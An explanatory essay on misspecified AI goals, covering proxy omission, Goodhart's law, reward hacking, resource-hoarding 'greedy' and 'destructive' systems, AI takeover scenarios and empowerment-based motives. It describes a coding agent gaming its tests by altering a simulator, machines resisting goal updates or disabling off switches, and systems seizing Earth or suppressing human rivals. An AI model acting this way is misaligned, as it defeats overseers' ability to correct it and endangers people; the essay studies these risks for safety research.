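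Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered updating the goal repeatedly. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or turns it off. The proxy should contain the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the extra utility from putting a little more of the shared budget into that attribute. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of a score s is 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/2 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 for the other two, so the designers' original proxy was the right one at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10, and the designers should turn the machine off.

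Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Each new goal contains only two attributes, the most sensitive and the least sensitive, and the machine holds the others fixed. If the scores start at (1, 1, 7, 7), the first goal could be ad revenue plus diversity, which changes the scores to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raises utility to 18. The second could then be engagement quality plus well-being, which changes the scores to (5, 5, 5, 5) and raises utility to 20.

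The remedy assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most at each moment, but the designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it. Updating is therefore more useful when the full list of attributes is too long to write down than when some of them can't be measured. The remedy also assumes that the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and that it won't destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. If it might, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to turn it off immediately. Finally, the machine must not interfere with the updates, as Omohundro's chess robot would have reason to do.

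### When an omission does little harm

The model assumes that everything a person values competes for the same resources, but some things don't. Someone may value the rings of Saturn, but a recommendation system can't turn them into ad revenue, so leaving them out of its goal does no harm. A far more capable machine might find a use for them, and the same omission could then become harmful.

An omission also matters less if the proxy tracks what it leaves out. If users clicked only on posts that left them better off, the system could not raise ad revenue without raising well-being. But the connection would have to hold for the extreme content that a powerful optimiser finds, as well as for the ordinary posts the designers tested it on.

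A short goal can also cover everything. The simple rule "make the lowest of the four scores as high as possible" leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). Most of the difficulty is in listing and measuring the scores. This qualifies Omohundro's claim about simple utility functions, since a short description makes omissions likely but not inevitable.

Machines might also retain some concern for what their evaluators don't measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which affect its evaluation. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer wants. The model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

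Suppose the designer values two qualities equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation makes the agent care twice as much about the measured quality as about the other, the agent gives it 80 per cent of its effort instead of half, and the total value of the work falls by only about 5 per cent. If the agent cared only about the evaluation, it would spend no effort on the unmeasured quality, and the value would fall by 29 per cent.

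Wang and Huang expected the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair needs one check, ten tools with 45 pairs need 55 checks, and a hundred tools with 4,950 pairs need 5,050. Evaluators who can manage five checks per tool would complete 91 per cent of the checks for ten tools but 10 per cent for a hundred. These counts don't measure the resulting harm, since many of the unchecked pairs may hardly matter.

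### Goodhart's law

Economists have long known that a proxy differs from the thing it stands for. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. It began with a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular in the 1990s, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

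Majka and El-Mhamdi formalised Goodhart's law by writing the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They studied how the average value of G changes among options whose proxy score is above some threshold, as that threshold rises. In the strong form of the law, the average falls to G's minimum. In the weak form, it stays below some level short of G's maximum. In the benign form, the proxy and the goal stop being correlated among the top options, but the average still rises towards G's maximum.

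The benign form occurs in the model when the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are independent and the goal has four times the variance, then on average about 80 per cent of a very high score comes from the goal and the rest from error. Choosing options with higher scores therefore continues to improve the goal.

The strong form occurs in another of their examples, where the error has a "heavy tail", meaning that extremely large errors are not so rare. The largest errors also tend to occur where the true value is low. In one version, almost all of a very high score is error, and doubling a high threshold cuts the average true value of the chosen options by about three quarters.

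*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation as turning from useless to harmful when the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi, however, found that the true value in their example falls faster when the tail is lighter, because of how the error depends on the goal. A designer therefore needs to know how the errors relate to the goal, as well as how large they can be. In the recommendation example, the omitted scores fall because the proxy rises, and data about ad revenue alone would not reveal this.

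### How small can a harmful error be?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only goals that ignore some attributes completely. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objected in 2026 that a simplified goal might instead respond to everything people care about, but less accurately. The paper identifies a condition under which a goal that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

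Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn unnecessarily, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. Suppose training guarantees that the machine's values are right for at least three of the four settings. A machine that gives the crash a value of 1 and is right about the other three settings meets this guarantee. A perfect optimiser with those values causes a crash every time, whereas setting the switches at random causes one a quarter of the time.

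Cross and colleagues proved that if people consider no state perfect, a guarantee of this kind rules out every catastrophic goal only if it allows no errors. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and a wrong value for just one setting is enough to make a goal catastrophic. The proof shows that such a goal could pass the test, but doesn't give the probability that one will. A machine that mixed up the two unnecessary turns would also have wrong values, but it would still send both trains straight.

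A goal can also fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state model. The model is like a laboratory where ordinary work is worth nothing and there is a 1 per cent chance each day to apply for a grant. Applying takes a day and is worth −1, and the discovery made the next day is worth 20. A machine that always goes on to make the discovery gains 19 every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day.

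Now suppose the designer gives the machine a reward of 1 for each day spent on an application, because applications lead to discoveries. The machine can earn 1 a day by working on applications forever, but only about 0.21 a day if it goes on to make discoveries, so it never moves on to discoveries. The true result is −1 every day, the worst possible in the model. The designer has left nothing out of the goal, which still gives discoveries their full value of 20.

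*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, argues more generally that a sufficiently capable machine with almost any fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, with the goal of reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do little damage, because nobody would accept its code.

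Their main theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D measures, in bits, the gap between the lowest acceptable performance and the performance an agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated goal. If the lowest acceptable performance is 0.5, maximising an unrelated goal achieves 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits. The goal must then contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

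Marklund and colleagues expected far larger numbers in practice. They suggested that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the agent couldn't achieve the first choices. The basic theorem assumes that the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. People can, since someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one would be bad too. The researchers allowed for this by grouping similar outcomes, and argued that the number of alternatives could still be enormous. Their conclusion therefore depends on their estimates of how many separate facts about human preferences a machine would need.

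They also proved that optimising an imperfect goal to a limited extent can do better than not optimising it at all, which they called "Goldilocks' Law". The recommendation example also has its best result halfway along the path. Their theorems cover fixed goals, and they left open whether continually updating the goal would prevent a catastrophe.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that almost any goal people specify would cause human extinction if a machine pursued it "to the extreme". They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis also sets no threshold for extreme optimisation, so it could be true even if no real machine ever becomes powerful enough for it to matter.

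They set out a four-step argument for the hypothesis:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives a machine reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and environment. People would also object, which could give the machine a reason to remove them first.
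4. Restrictions on what the machine may do will fail if it is powerful enough.

They illustrated the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, rub out the chalk, or do something its designers never thought of.

A mathematical model can test this argument only if it includes the features the argument depends on. For example, if the machine in a model has one button for "help" and one for "harm", specifying the right goal is trivial. The argument's first step is then false by construction, so we can't use the model to learn whether that step holds in reality. The table applies the conditions to the recommendation example and the Bit Universe.

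| What a model needs | Recommendation example | Bit Universe |
|---|---|---|
| Human concerns are not basic elements of the model | No: well-being is one of the four scores | No: the residents' interests are patterns of bits |
| The machine can change or dismantle almost anything | Partly: it can change only four scores | Yes: it can burn any ordered bit |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | No | Only if we read a burned region that way |
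| The machine has ways around restrictions | No | No |
| Experts can find the best strategy and prove it | Yes | Yes |

The fourth condition requires at least one of four things: other agents or powerful processes that react to the machine, a way for the machine to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world and within the machine's reach, or features of the world that its designer doesn't know about. The railway junction has none of these, and "crash" is one of its basic elements. Kovarik and colleagues also required a model to be an honest attempt to describe reality. They treated the last condition in the table differently from the others because a model that doesn't meet it can still be useful for experiments.

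Each added feature makes a model harder to solve, so any model rich enough to test the whole argument may be too complicated for rigorous proof. Experiments might require building the machines that could be dangerous. If so, the lack of a proof that AI could cause extinction is weak evidence that AI is safe. The lack of a proof also doesn't support the hypothesis that AI could cause extinction.

They suggested that researchers could study parts of the argument separately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems start from an incomplete goal and show what happens to the omitted attributes, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern the incentive to take resources. Neither set addresses the fourth step, because the machine in both models has no restrictions to get around. Kovarik and colleagues thought that repeatedly updating the goal would not solve the problem, since a machine that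 learns continuously from human feedback may in effect be maximising human approval, which is itself a proxy.

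## What would a system do if its goal were to control matter and free energy?

Omohundro's greedy system is rewarded for the resources themselves, so it would seek them whether or not they were useful for anything else. The remaining questions are what it would do to get them and whether it would have any reason to spare the Earth.

### Free energy in physics

Energy never disappears, but it can become unavailable for work. A litre of water at 90°C in a room at 20°C gives off about 290 kilojoules of heat as it cools. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference could turn about 30 of those kilojoules into work, enough to lift an adult more than 40 metres. If the water cools on a table instead, all 290 kilojoules stay in the room, but with everything at the same temperature, no engine there can turn them into work. Cooling on the table destroyed the water's free energy, which was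 the 30 kilojoules of work an ideal engine could have done. Physicists have several exact definitions of free energy for different conditions, and engineers call the version used here "exergy".

Petrol, food and charged batteries are stores of free energy. So is hydrogen, which releases energy when it fuses into helium inside a star.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the term "free energy" differently. In his theory of the brain, it is a statistical quantity that reflects how badly the brain's model of the world fits its sensory input, and the brain acts to keep it low. The mathematics resembles that of physics, but this kind of free energy cannot do physical work.

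### A utility function with two terms

Omohundro defined the greedy system in words. One way to write its utility function is:

U = a × M + b × F

M is the mass in kilograms, and F the free energy in joules, that the system controls at some distant final date. The designer chooses the positive weights a and b. Neither of the formula's two terms measures life, so a forest adds to the score only through its mass and free energy.

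"Control" is hard to define. A system might control a coal seam by owning it, guarding the mine or having dug up the coal. Physics has exact definitions of mass and free energy but none of control, so a working program would need a longer definition than the formula implies. If the designer defined control as whatever the ownership register lists, the system could raise its score by falsifying the register.

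Extra matter helps the chess robot only by letting it win more games, and the robot uses up energy in playing them. If it already wins every game it can arrange, another kilogram adds nothing. The greedy system's score rises by the same amount for the trillionth kilogram as for the first, so no amount completes its task. The cheap-lunch theorems had to assume that resources from people's region were useful somewhere else, but here those resources count directly toward the system's score.

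The two terms affect people differently. The mass term counts 70 kilograms of living person the same as 70 kilograms of rock, provided the system controls both. A system with only this term could control the Earth and leave everyone alive. Under the free-energy term, living things lower the system's score because they turn free energy into waste heat. A person uses about 100 watts, or roughly 3 billion joules a year, and the system would score higher if it stored that energy instead.

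### How much energy there is

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ watts |
| Minimum energy to erase one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules |

The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which is still about 8,500 times the power people use. One second of the Sun's total output would supply humanity at its present rate of use for about 600,000 years. The living matter on land is a much smaller source, holding about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day.

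The last row of the table is based on the work of the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing a bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, the Sun's output is enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits every second.

### Why a hoarder would start by spending

Using a joule lowers F by one joule, so a greedy system would use energy only if it expected to gain more by the final date than it used. At first, almost any use of energy for growth would meet this condition.

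Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how quickly such growth could happen. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, and wanted to know how hard it would be to spread to other galaxies. In their plan, automated machines first take Mercury apart and use the metal to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

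The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them;
- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet, at about 9 million joules per kilogram;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years.

A square metre of collector weighs about 4 kilograms and, on these assumptions, takes about 700 million joules to build. It then delivers about 3,000 watts, which replaces that energy in less than three days. In five years, it delivers enough energy to build about 670 more square metres, so roughly six rounds of building turn the first square kilometre into a complete swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass used in the last four.

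A system rewarded for accumulating energy would therefore begin by using nearly all the energy it had. It would also have reason to start early, because most of the Sun's light escapes into space until it finishes the swarm.

The second stage of the plan is to send self-copying probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each probe weighs 30 grams. Electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm launch the probes, so they need to carry rocket fuel only for slowing down. Launching enough probes for every galaxy within reach takes at most six hours of the Sun's output. Probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about 4 billion at 99 per cent of it. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of range, so every delay lowers the highest score a greedy system could reach.

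These figures depend heavily on the size of the machine. If each one weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would use about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's energy output. Armstrong and Sandberg thought the weakest parts of their design were its assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency. With ten times as many large dust particles, probes would struggle to get beyond our local group of galaxies. A greedy system would also have to decide whether it still controlled a galaxy run by a distant copy of itself, which again depends on how the designer defined control.

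### Rivals

The greedy function contains no penalty for what others have. However, a star controlled by a rival adds nothing to the system's score, and the rival might use it to take more. Like the chess robot, the system therefore has reason to reach resources before others do. It gains more by capturing a rival's fuel than by destroying it, since burned fuel is worth nothing to either of them.

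Armstrong and Sandberg described how even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might be drawn into the same race. It might fear that others would use those galaxies against it. It would also know that the others had the same fear, and that one side's defensive moves look like attacks to the other. The safest course would be to take everything first, which would require few resources, and leave behind "police probes" to stop anyone else from using it. For a greedy system, those probes would also raise its score directly.

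### Storing energy instead of using it

Eventually, the system would have no way to gain more matter and free energy than it used up in the process. From then on, every joule it used would lower its score, so it would shut down whatever it didn't need to guard its stores.

The Sun would be a problem for such a system because it keeps turning hydrogen, a good store of energy, into light, and collectors can save only some of the light's energy. The forum post *on eating the sun* predicts that advanced AI will turn most of the Sun into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. One commenter pointed out that taking the Sun apart can be reversed, unlike letting it burn. Another estimated that overcoming the Sun's gravity to pull it apart would take about 20 million years of its energy output. The Sun has enough fuel for billions of years, so this would use less than one per cent of the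 energy the system could save. It is far less certain that anyone could build the equipment, and some readers complained that the post barely argued for this.

The system could hoard energy and still think. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that a computer can in principle borrow energy from a battery for each logical step and return it afterwards. Landauer's minimum energy loss applies only when the computer erases information, for example to correct errors.

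A computer's energy does limit its speed. It can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is its energy and ħ is a constant from quantum physics. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd did not expect anyone to build such a computer. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun produces. He gave a lower figure, about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, for a kilogram of ordinary matter storing roughly one bit on each atomic nucleus.

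Omohundro used a still more cautious figure from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose design for a mechanical computer weighs one milligram, uses one kilowatt and performs 10¹⁹ operations per second. The energy that people use today could run 20 billion of these computers, which would together weigh 20 tonnes. A greedy system could therefore do a great deal of planning with a tiny share of the solar system. The chess robot might turn the rest into more computers to improve its play, but the greedy system would gain nothing from more computers once its plans were good enough.

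### The destructive system

The destructive system's reward for burning free energy quickly could be written as:

U = B₁ + γB₂ + γ²B₃ + …

Bₜ is the free energy the system uses up in year t. The number γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes free energy used up earlier count for more.

If γ is 0.9, a system that burns 100 units of fuel this year scores 100. If it could double its fuel by waiting until next year, it would burn 200 units then and score 180, so it waits. If its fuel would grow by only 5 per cent, it would burn 105 units next year and score 94.5, so it burns everything this year.

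A destructive system with good opportunities for growth would therefore behave much like a greedy one at first. Both might spend decades building the same solar collectors. When growth slowed, the greedy system would start saving free energy, while the destructive one would start burning it. People on Earth might not be able to tell which system they faced until it was too late to respond.

Omohundro compared stopping harmful systems in general to fighting forest fires. A forest is a store of free energy, and a fire is fairly easy to put out early on but can be extremely hard to contain once it has grown. The comparison fits the destructive system best, but even there it understates the danger, because a system that plans ahead could save some fuel to cross a firebreak that would stop a fire.

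If nobody stops a system early, the outcome may depend on how its resources compare with those of its opponents. Omohundro expected that a side with too little matter or free energy could not defend itself. An attacker with a large enough advantage could assign an overwhelming force to each small part of the defence. If the gap were smaller, a weaker defender might survive for a long time. Nobody knows how large the advantage has to be, and Omohundro thought we would need to know before we could be confident of stopping a harmful system.

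Fighting also uses energy inefficiently. A system at peace can keep its machines compact and run them with little waste, but in a war it has to spread them out and act quickly. The extra energy use gives a greedy system a reason to avoid war, while a destructive system would count it as part of the reward.

### Would the system leave the Earth alone?

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued that people and AI systems have no reason to fight, because people can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe. He predicted that AI systems would "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. Tipler was writing about AI in general, but his argument seems to apply especially well to a greedy system, since nearly all the matter and energy it could use is outside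 the Earth, which has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass.

Suppose the system can gain an amount S of resources from space and E from the Earth, but would lose C by taking the Earth. If it leaves the Earth alone, it gets S. If it takes both, it gets S + E − C. However large S is, it appears in both totals, so taking the Earth is better whenever E is greater than C. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made this argument in reply to Tipler.

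Suppose the system built a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. To keep the Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap that followed the planet's orbit. Filling the gap would take about 700 million joules per square metre, and the added collectors, like the rest of the swarm, would recover that energy in less than three days. The system would therefore fill the gap unless people could make doing so take far more resources. Tipler's argument also does not account for the Earth's dependence on the Sun. A system that left the Earth and never returned could still freeze it by blocking its sunlight.

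The objection would be right if C were large enough, and in the early years it might be. C includes everything the system would lose elsewhere by taking the Earth. If a war with people delayed the completion of the swarm by one day, the system would lose as much energy as reaches the Earth in six million years. For a young system with few machines, the Earth's sunlight would not be worth that risk. This might protect the Earth only until the swarm was complete, because the system would then lose much less energy from a delay.

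People might also threaten the system by building a competitor. Suppose that, if left free, they had a one in a million chance of building a rival system that ended up with half of everything. The expected loss would be half a millionth of the total, which is more than a thousand times the Earth's share of the Sun's light. On these numbers, the system would have a much stronger reason to stop people from building rivals than to take their sunlight. It wouldn't necessarily have to kill them, since watching and disarming them might take fewer resources.

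In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expected people to fight back against an AI takeover rather than die passively as industry expanded around them. He therefore thought the likely outcomes were relatively few deaths or extinction. The calculation with E and C suggests why resistance could lead to either. Resistance makes the Earth harder to take, but it also makes people more dangerous to leave alone.

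Tipler could also be right about a system that gave even a little weight to human survival. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. A very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough, though it might not be if the system were very impatient, or if several AI systems were racing one another and could not accept any delay. Greenblatt estimated that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent and, on average, about half of all people would die.

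The greedy function gives human survival no weight, so the system would not give up even a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. A designer could add a third term that heavily rewarded human survival. The function would still be short, and the system might then spare people. But it could satisfy the new term by keeping some people in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans, a possibility that Greenblatt also raised. The designer would have to specify what kind of survival counts, and each condition would make the function longer.

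### Bargaining over a protected zone

If a greedy system were not strong enough to take everything, people could offer it matter or energy in exchange for peace. A destructive system is harder to bargain with because its goal is destruction. Omohundro reported Bostrom's suggestion that, if such a system is unsure whether it will survive, others could offer it a better chance of destroying something in exchange for a "protected zone". The two sides would build a new agent to replace them both. Its utility function would reward destruction outside the zone and progress toward the other side's goals inside it.

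Suppose there are 100 units of free energy. If the destructive system and people fight, the system has a 40 per cent chance of winning and burning all of it, and otherwise burns none. On average, fighting leaves 40 units burned and 60 for people. If people value every unit equally, no bargain can make both sides better off than fighting would, because each unit is either burned or kept. Avoiding the waste of war doesn't help either, because wasted energy serves the destructive system's goal.

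A bargain is possible if people need some units much more than others. Suppose 10 units are enough for everything they care about. If they let the system burn the other 90, it burns more than twice the 40 units it could otherwise expect, and their chance of keeping what they need rises from 60 per cent to 100 per cent. The system would accept any protected zone smaller than 60 units. But if its chance of winning were 95 per cent, it would accept a zone of at most 5 units, which is less than people need. They would therefore have to make the bargain while they could still plausibly win.

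Carrying out the agreement would be dangerous. Both sides have to hand over their power to the new agent, and if one does so first, the other could keep its own. Omohundro saw many opportunities for deception and thought each side would need strong assurance that the other was keeping to the terms. He suggested formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof could cover the new agent's program, but it couldn't rule out a hidden copy of the destructive system.

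People would also have to write their own goals into the new agent, and anything they left out might disappear even inside the zone. They would need to choose the boundary carefully. A zone containing the Earth but not the Sun would leave the planet's main source of free energy outside, where the new agent's utility function would reward using it up as quickly as possible.

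## Has anyone proposed or built a system rewarded for energy use or control?

Omohundro invented the greedy and destructive systems as warnings, but well-meaning people have recommended similar goals, first for human conduct and later for software.

### Energy as a guide to conduct

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, published *Der energetische Imperativ* ("The Energetic Imperative") in 1912. Its rule was to use energy rather than waste it. Every real process destroys some free energy, so Ostwald thought people should get as much as possible out of the energy they used. He counted war and the effort of translating between languages as waste, and he campaigned for an international language.

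Ostwald's rule doesn't require anyone to gather energy, and "waste" has meaning only for people who already have purposes. To make a machine follow the rule, a designer would first have to define useful work. If the designer scored the machine only on how little free energy it wasted, it would do best by switching everything off. If the score were useful work per joule, a crane could raise it by lifting only the load it handled most efficiently.

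Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a recent online movement for faster technological and economic growth. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted on the blog of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, bases the movement's thermodynamic argument on the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which concerns how matter rearranges itself when energy flows through it. The Notes conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy" (entropy is a measure of disorder). On this view, evolution, intelligence and capitalism are forms of the same process.

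The Notes recommend helping the process along. They argue that governments should leave new technologies to free markets, because regulation reduces the variety that lets a civilisation adapt. They also recommend that civilisation look for energy beyond the solar system, and state that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post, describes this supposed law of growth as central to the movement. But thermodynamics determines which changes can happen by themselves, not how fast they happen. The books in a library would release free energy if they burned, yet they can sit on the shelves for centuries. Even if energy use did tend to grow, that would not be a reason to promote its growth. One reader of the Notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because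 it is the "will of the universe" that the patient's nutrients return to the soil.

The Notes are advice to people and markets, and they assign no scores to outcomes. The goal they set for civilisation also includes turning free energy into "utility", so energy use alone doesn't meet it. A programmer who kept only the phrase about capturing free energy and turning it into entropy would have something close to the destructive system. Per kilogram, that system would score higher with electric kettles than with people, because a one-kilogram kettle gives off about 2,000 watts, while a person gives off 100 watts in total, or about 1.4 per kilogram.

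### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of control called empowerment in 2005, and researchers have used it in many programs since. They wanted to give an artificial agent a motive of its own without writing a separate goal for every task. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes this motive as a stepping stone to more complex behaviour. It also cites experiments in which people found situations with little empowerment frustrating and performed better when they had more of it.

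Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, defined it as a channel capacity, the quantity engineers use for the most information a telephone line can reliably carry. Here the "line" runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors:

E(s) = maxₚ I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) × P(s′ | s, a) × log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′)]

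The agent starts in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that its sensors will read s′ after action a, and P(s′) is the average of those probabilities over all the actions. The sum over every action and reading is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the action, and "maxₚ" selects the agent's action probabilities p(a) that make this number largest.

The formula is much simpler if each action has only one possible result. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent that can't affect anything has an empowerment of zero bits, and one with perfect control over N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits.

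Suppose a robot is in a room of three by three squares. At each step, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Its sensor reports which square it is in.

| Starting square | Squares it can reach in one move | Empowerment, one move | Empowerment, two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3.17 bits |
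| Any square, if locked in | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises its empowerment goes to the centre and stays there. The formula is calculated as if the robot tried out all its moves, but Salge and colleagues pointed out that an empowerment-driven agent doesn't behave that way. It seeks places where it could do many things, whether or not it ever does them. It resembles the greedy system, which stores free energy without having anything to use it for.

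However, empowerment grows much more slowly than a stockpile. The robot has to double the number of outcomes it can bring about to gain one bit, whereas the greedy system's score doubles when its resources double. The designer's choice of sensor also affects which parts of the world the agent tries to control, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as a filter that selects them. If the robot's sensor detected only the column, the middle of the top row would be as good as the centre.

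People can lower an agent's empowerment without meaning to. Suppose a robot can turn a lamp on or off, but a person then flips the switch at random half the time. Whatever the robot does, the lamp has an even chance of being on, so the robot has no control over it. If the robot locks the person out, it gains one bit of empowerment. The formula doesn't penalize locking the door, or disabling an off switch that would reduce the robot's empowerment to zero.

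### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical version of keeping one's options open. They considered all the paths a system might follow from its present state over a period τ. The entropy of those paths is high when many different ones are about equally likely. A "causal entropic force" then pushes the system towards states from which that entropy is higher:

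F = T × ∇S(τ)

S(τ) is the entropy of the possible paths, ∇ gives the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. The force depends only on paths up to a time τ ahead.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position, the pole could easily reach any other angle.
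- A large disc, standing in for an animal, knocked a small disc into a narrow tube and so freed another disc that it couldn't reach directly.
- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string together and brought an object within reach.

They compared the last two results to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. The behaviour appeared only if the system looked far enough ahead. For the pole, that meant looking ahead for longer than the pole would take to swing through half a circle.

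In an interview with the website io9, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence might emerge from the effort to control all possible futures, the reverse of the usual assumption that a machine would become intelligent first and then try to take over the world. He described an earlier experiment in which the software, balancing on a pogo stick, found a pattern of hops that broke the simulation. Asked whether such a superintelligence would be friendly, he said there was no universal answer yet, though he thought cooperation could emerge where it opened up more futures than competition.

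*Comment* (Kappen, 2013) argues that the theory does not explain the simpler demonstrations. For example, if a walker on an endless line tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results, or 10 bits of entropy. This is true wherever the walker starts, so the force would not push the walker either way. Kappen showed that the entropy is also the same from every starting point in much more complicated systems, provided that time advances in steps and the random jolts are equally strong everywhere. In his view, walls that bounce the particle back don't change the result.

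If time is continuous instead, the path entropy becomes infinite. Kappen could get a finite quantity by comparing the system with a reference system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified one. He acknowledged that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. In another comment on the article, the physicist Enrique Canessa (2013) called its central claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true". The simulations may have produced the reported behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the published principle caused it.

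Path entropy also differs from control. A coin that somebody else tosses adds one bit to the entropy of the future but nothing to an agent's empowerment. In the three-by-three room, where every move has only one possible result, the causal entropic force is zero, although the robot has up to 2.32 bits of empowerment over one move. The force also doesn't reward burning fuel, so despite the thermodynamic language it is not a version of the destructive system.

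### Giving the control to people

A machine could instead maximise the empowerment of a person. It would then help without having to guess, perhaps wrongly, what the person wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models that suggest code. They trained the assistant to complete predictable code, because each keystroke there carries little information about the finished program, and to stop where the programmer had a real choice to make.

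Their method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in sixteen, and the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The first three words have a combined probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.03, so the assistant learns to suggest three words.

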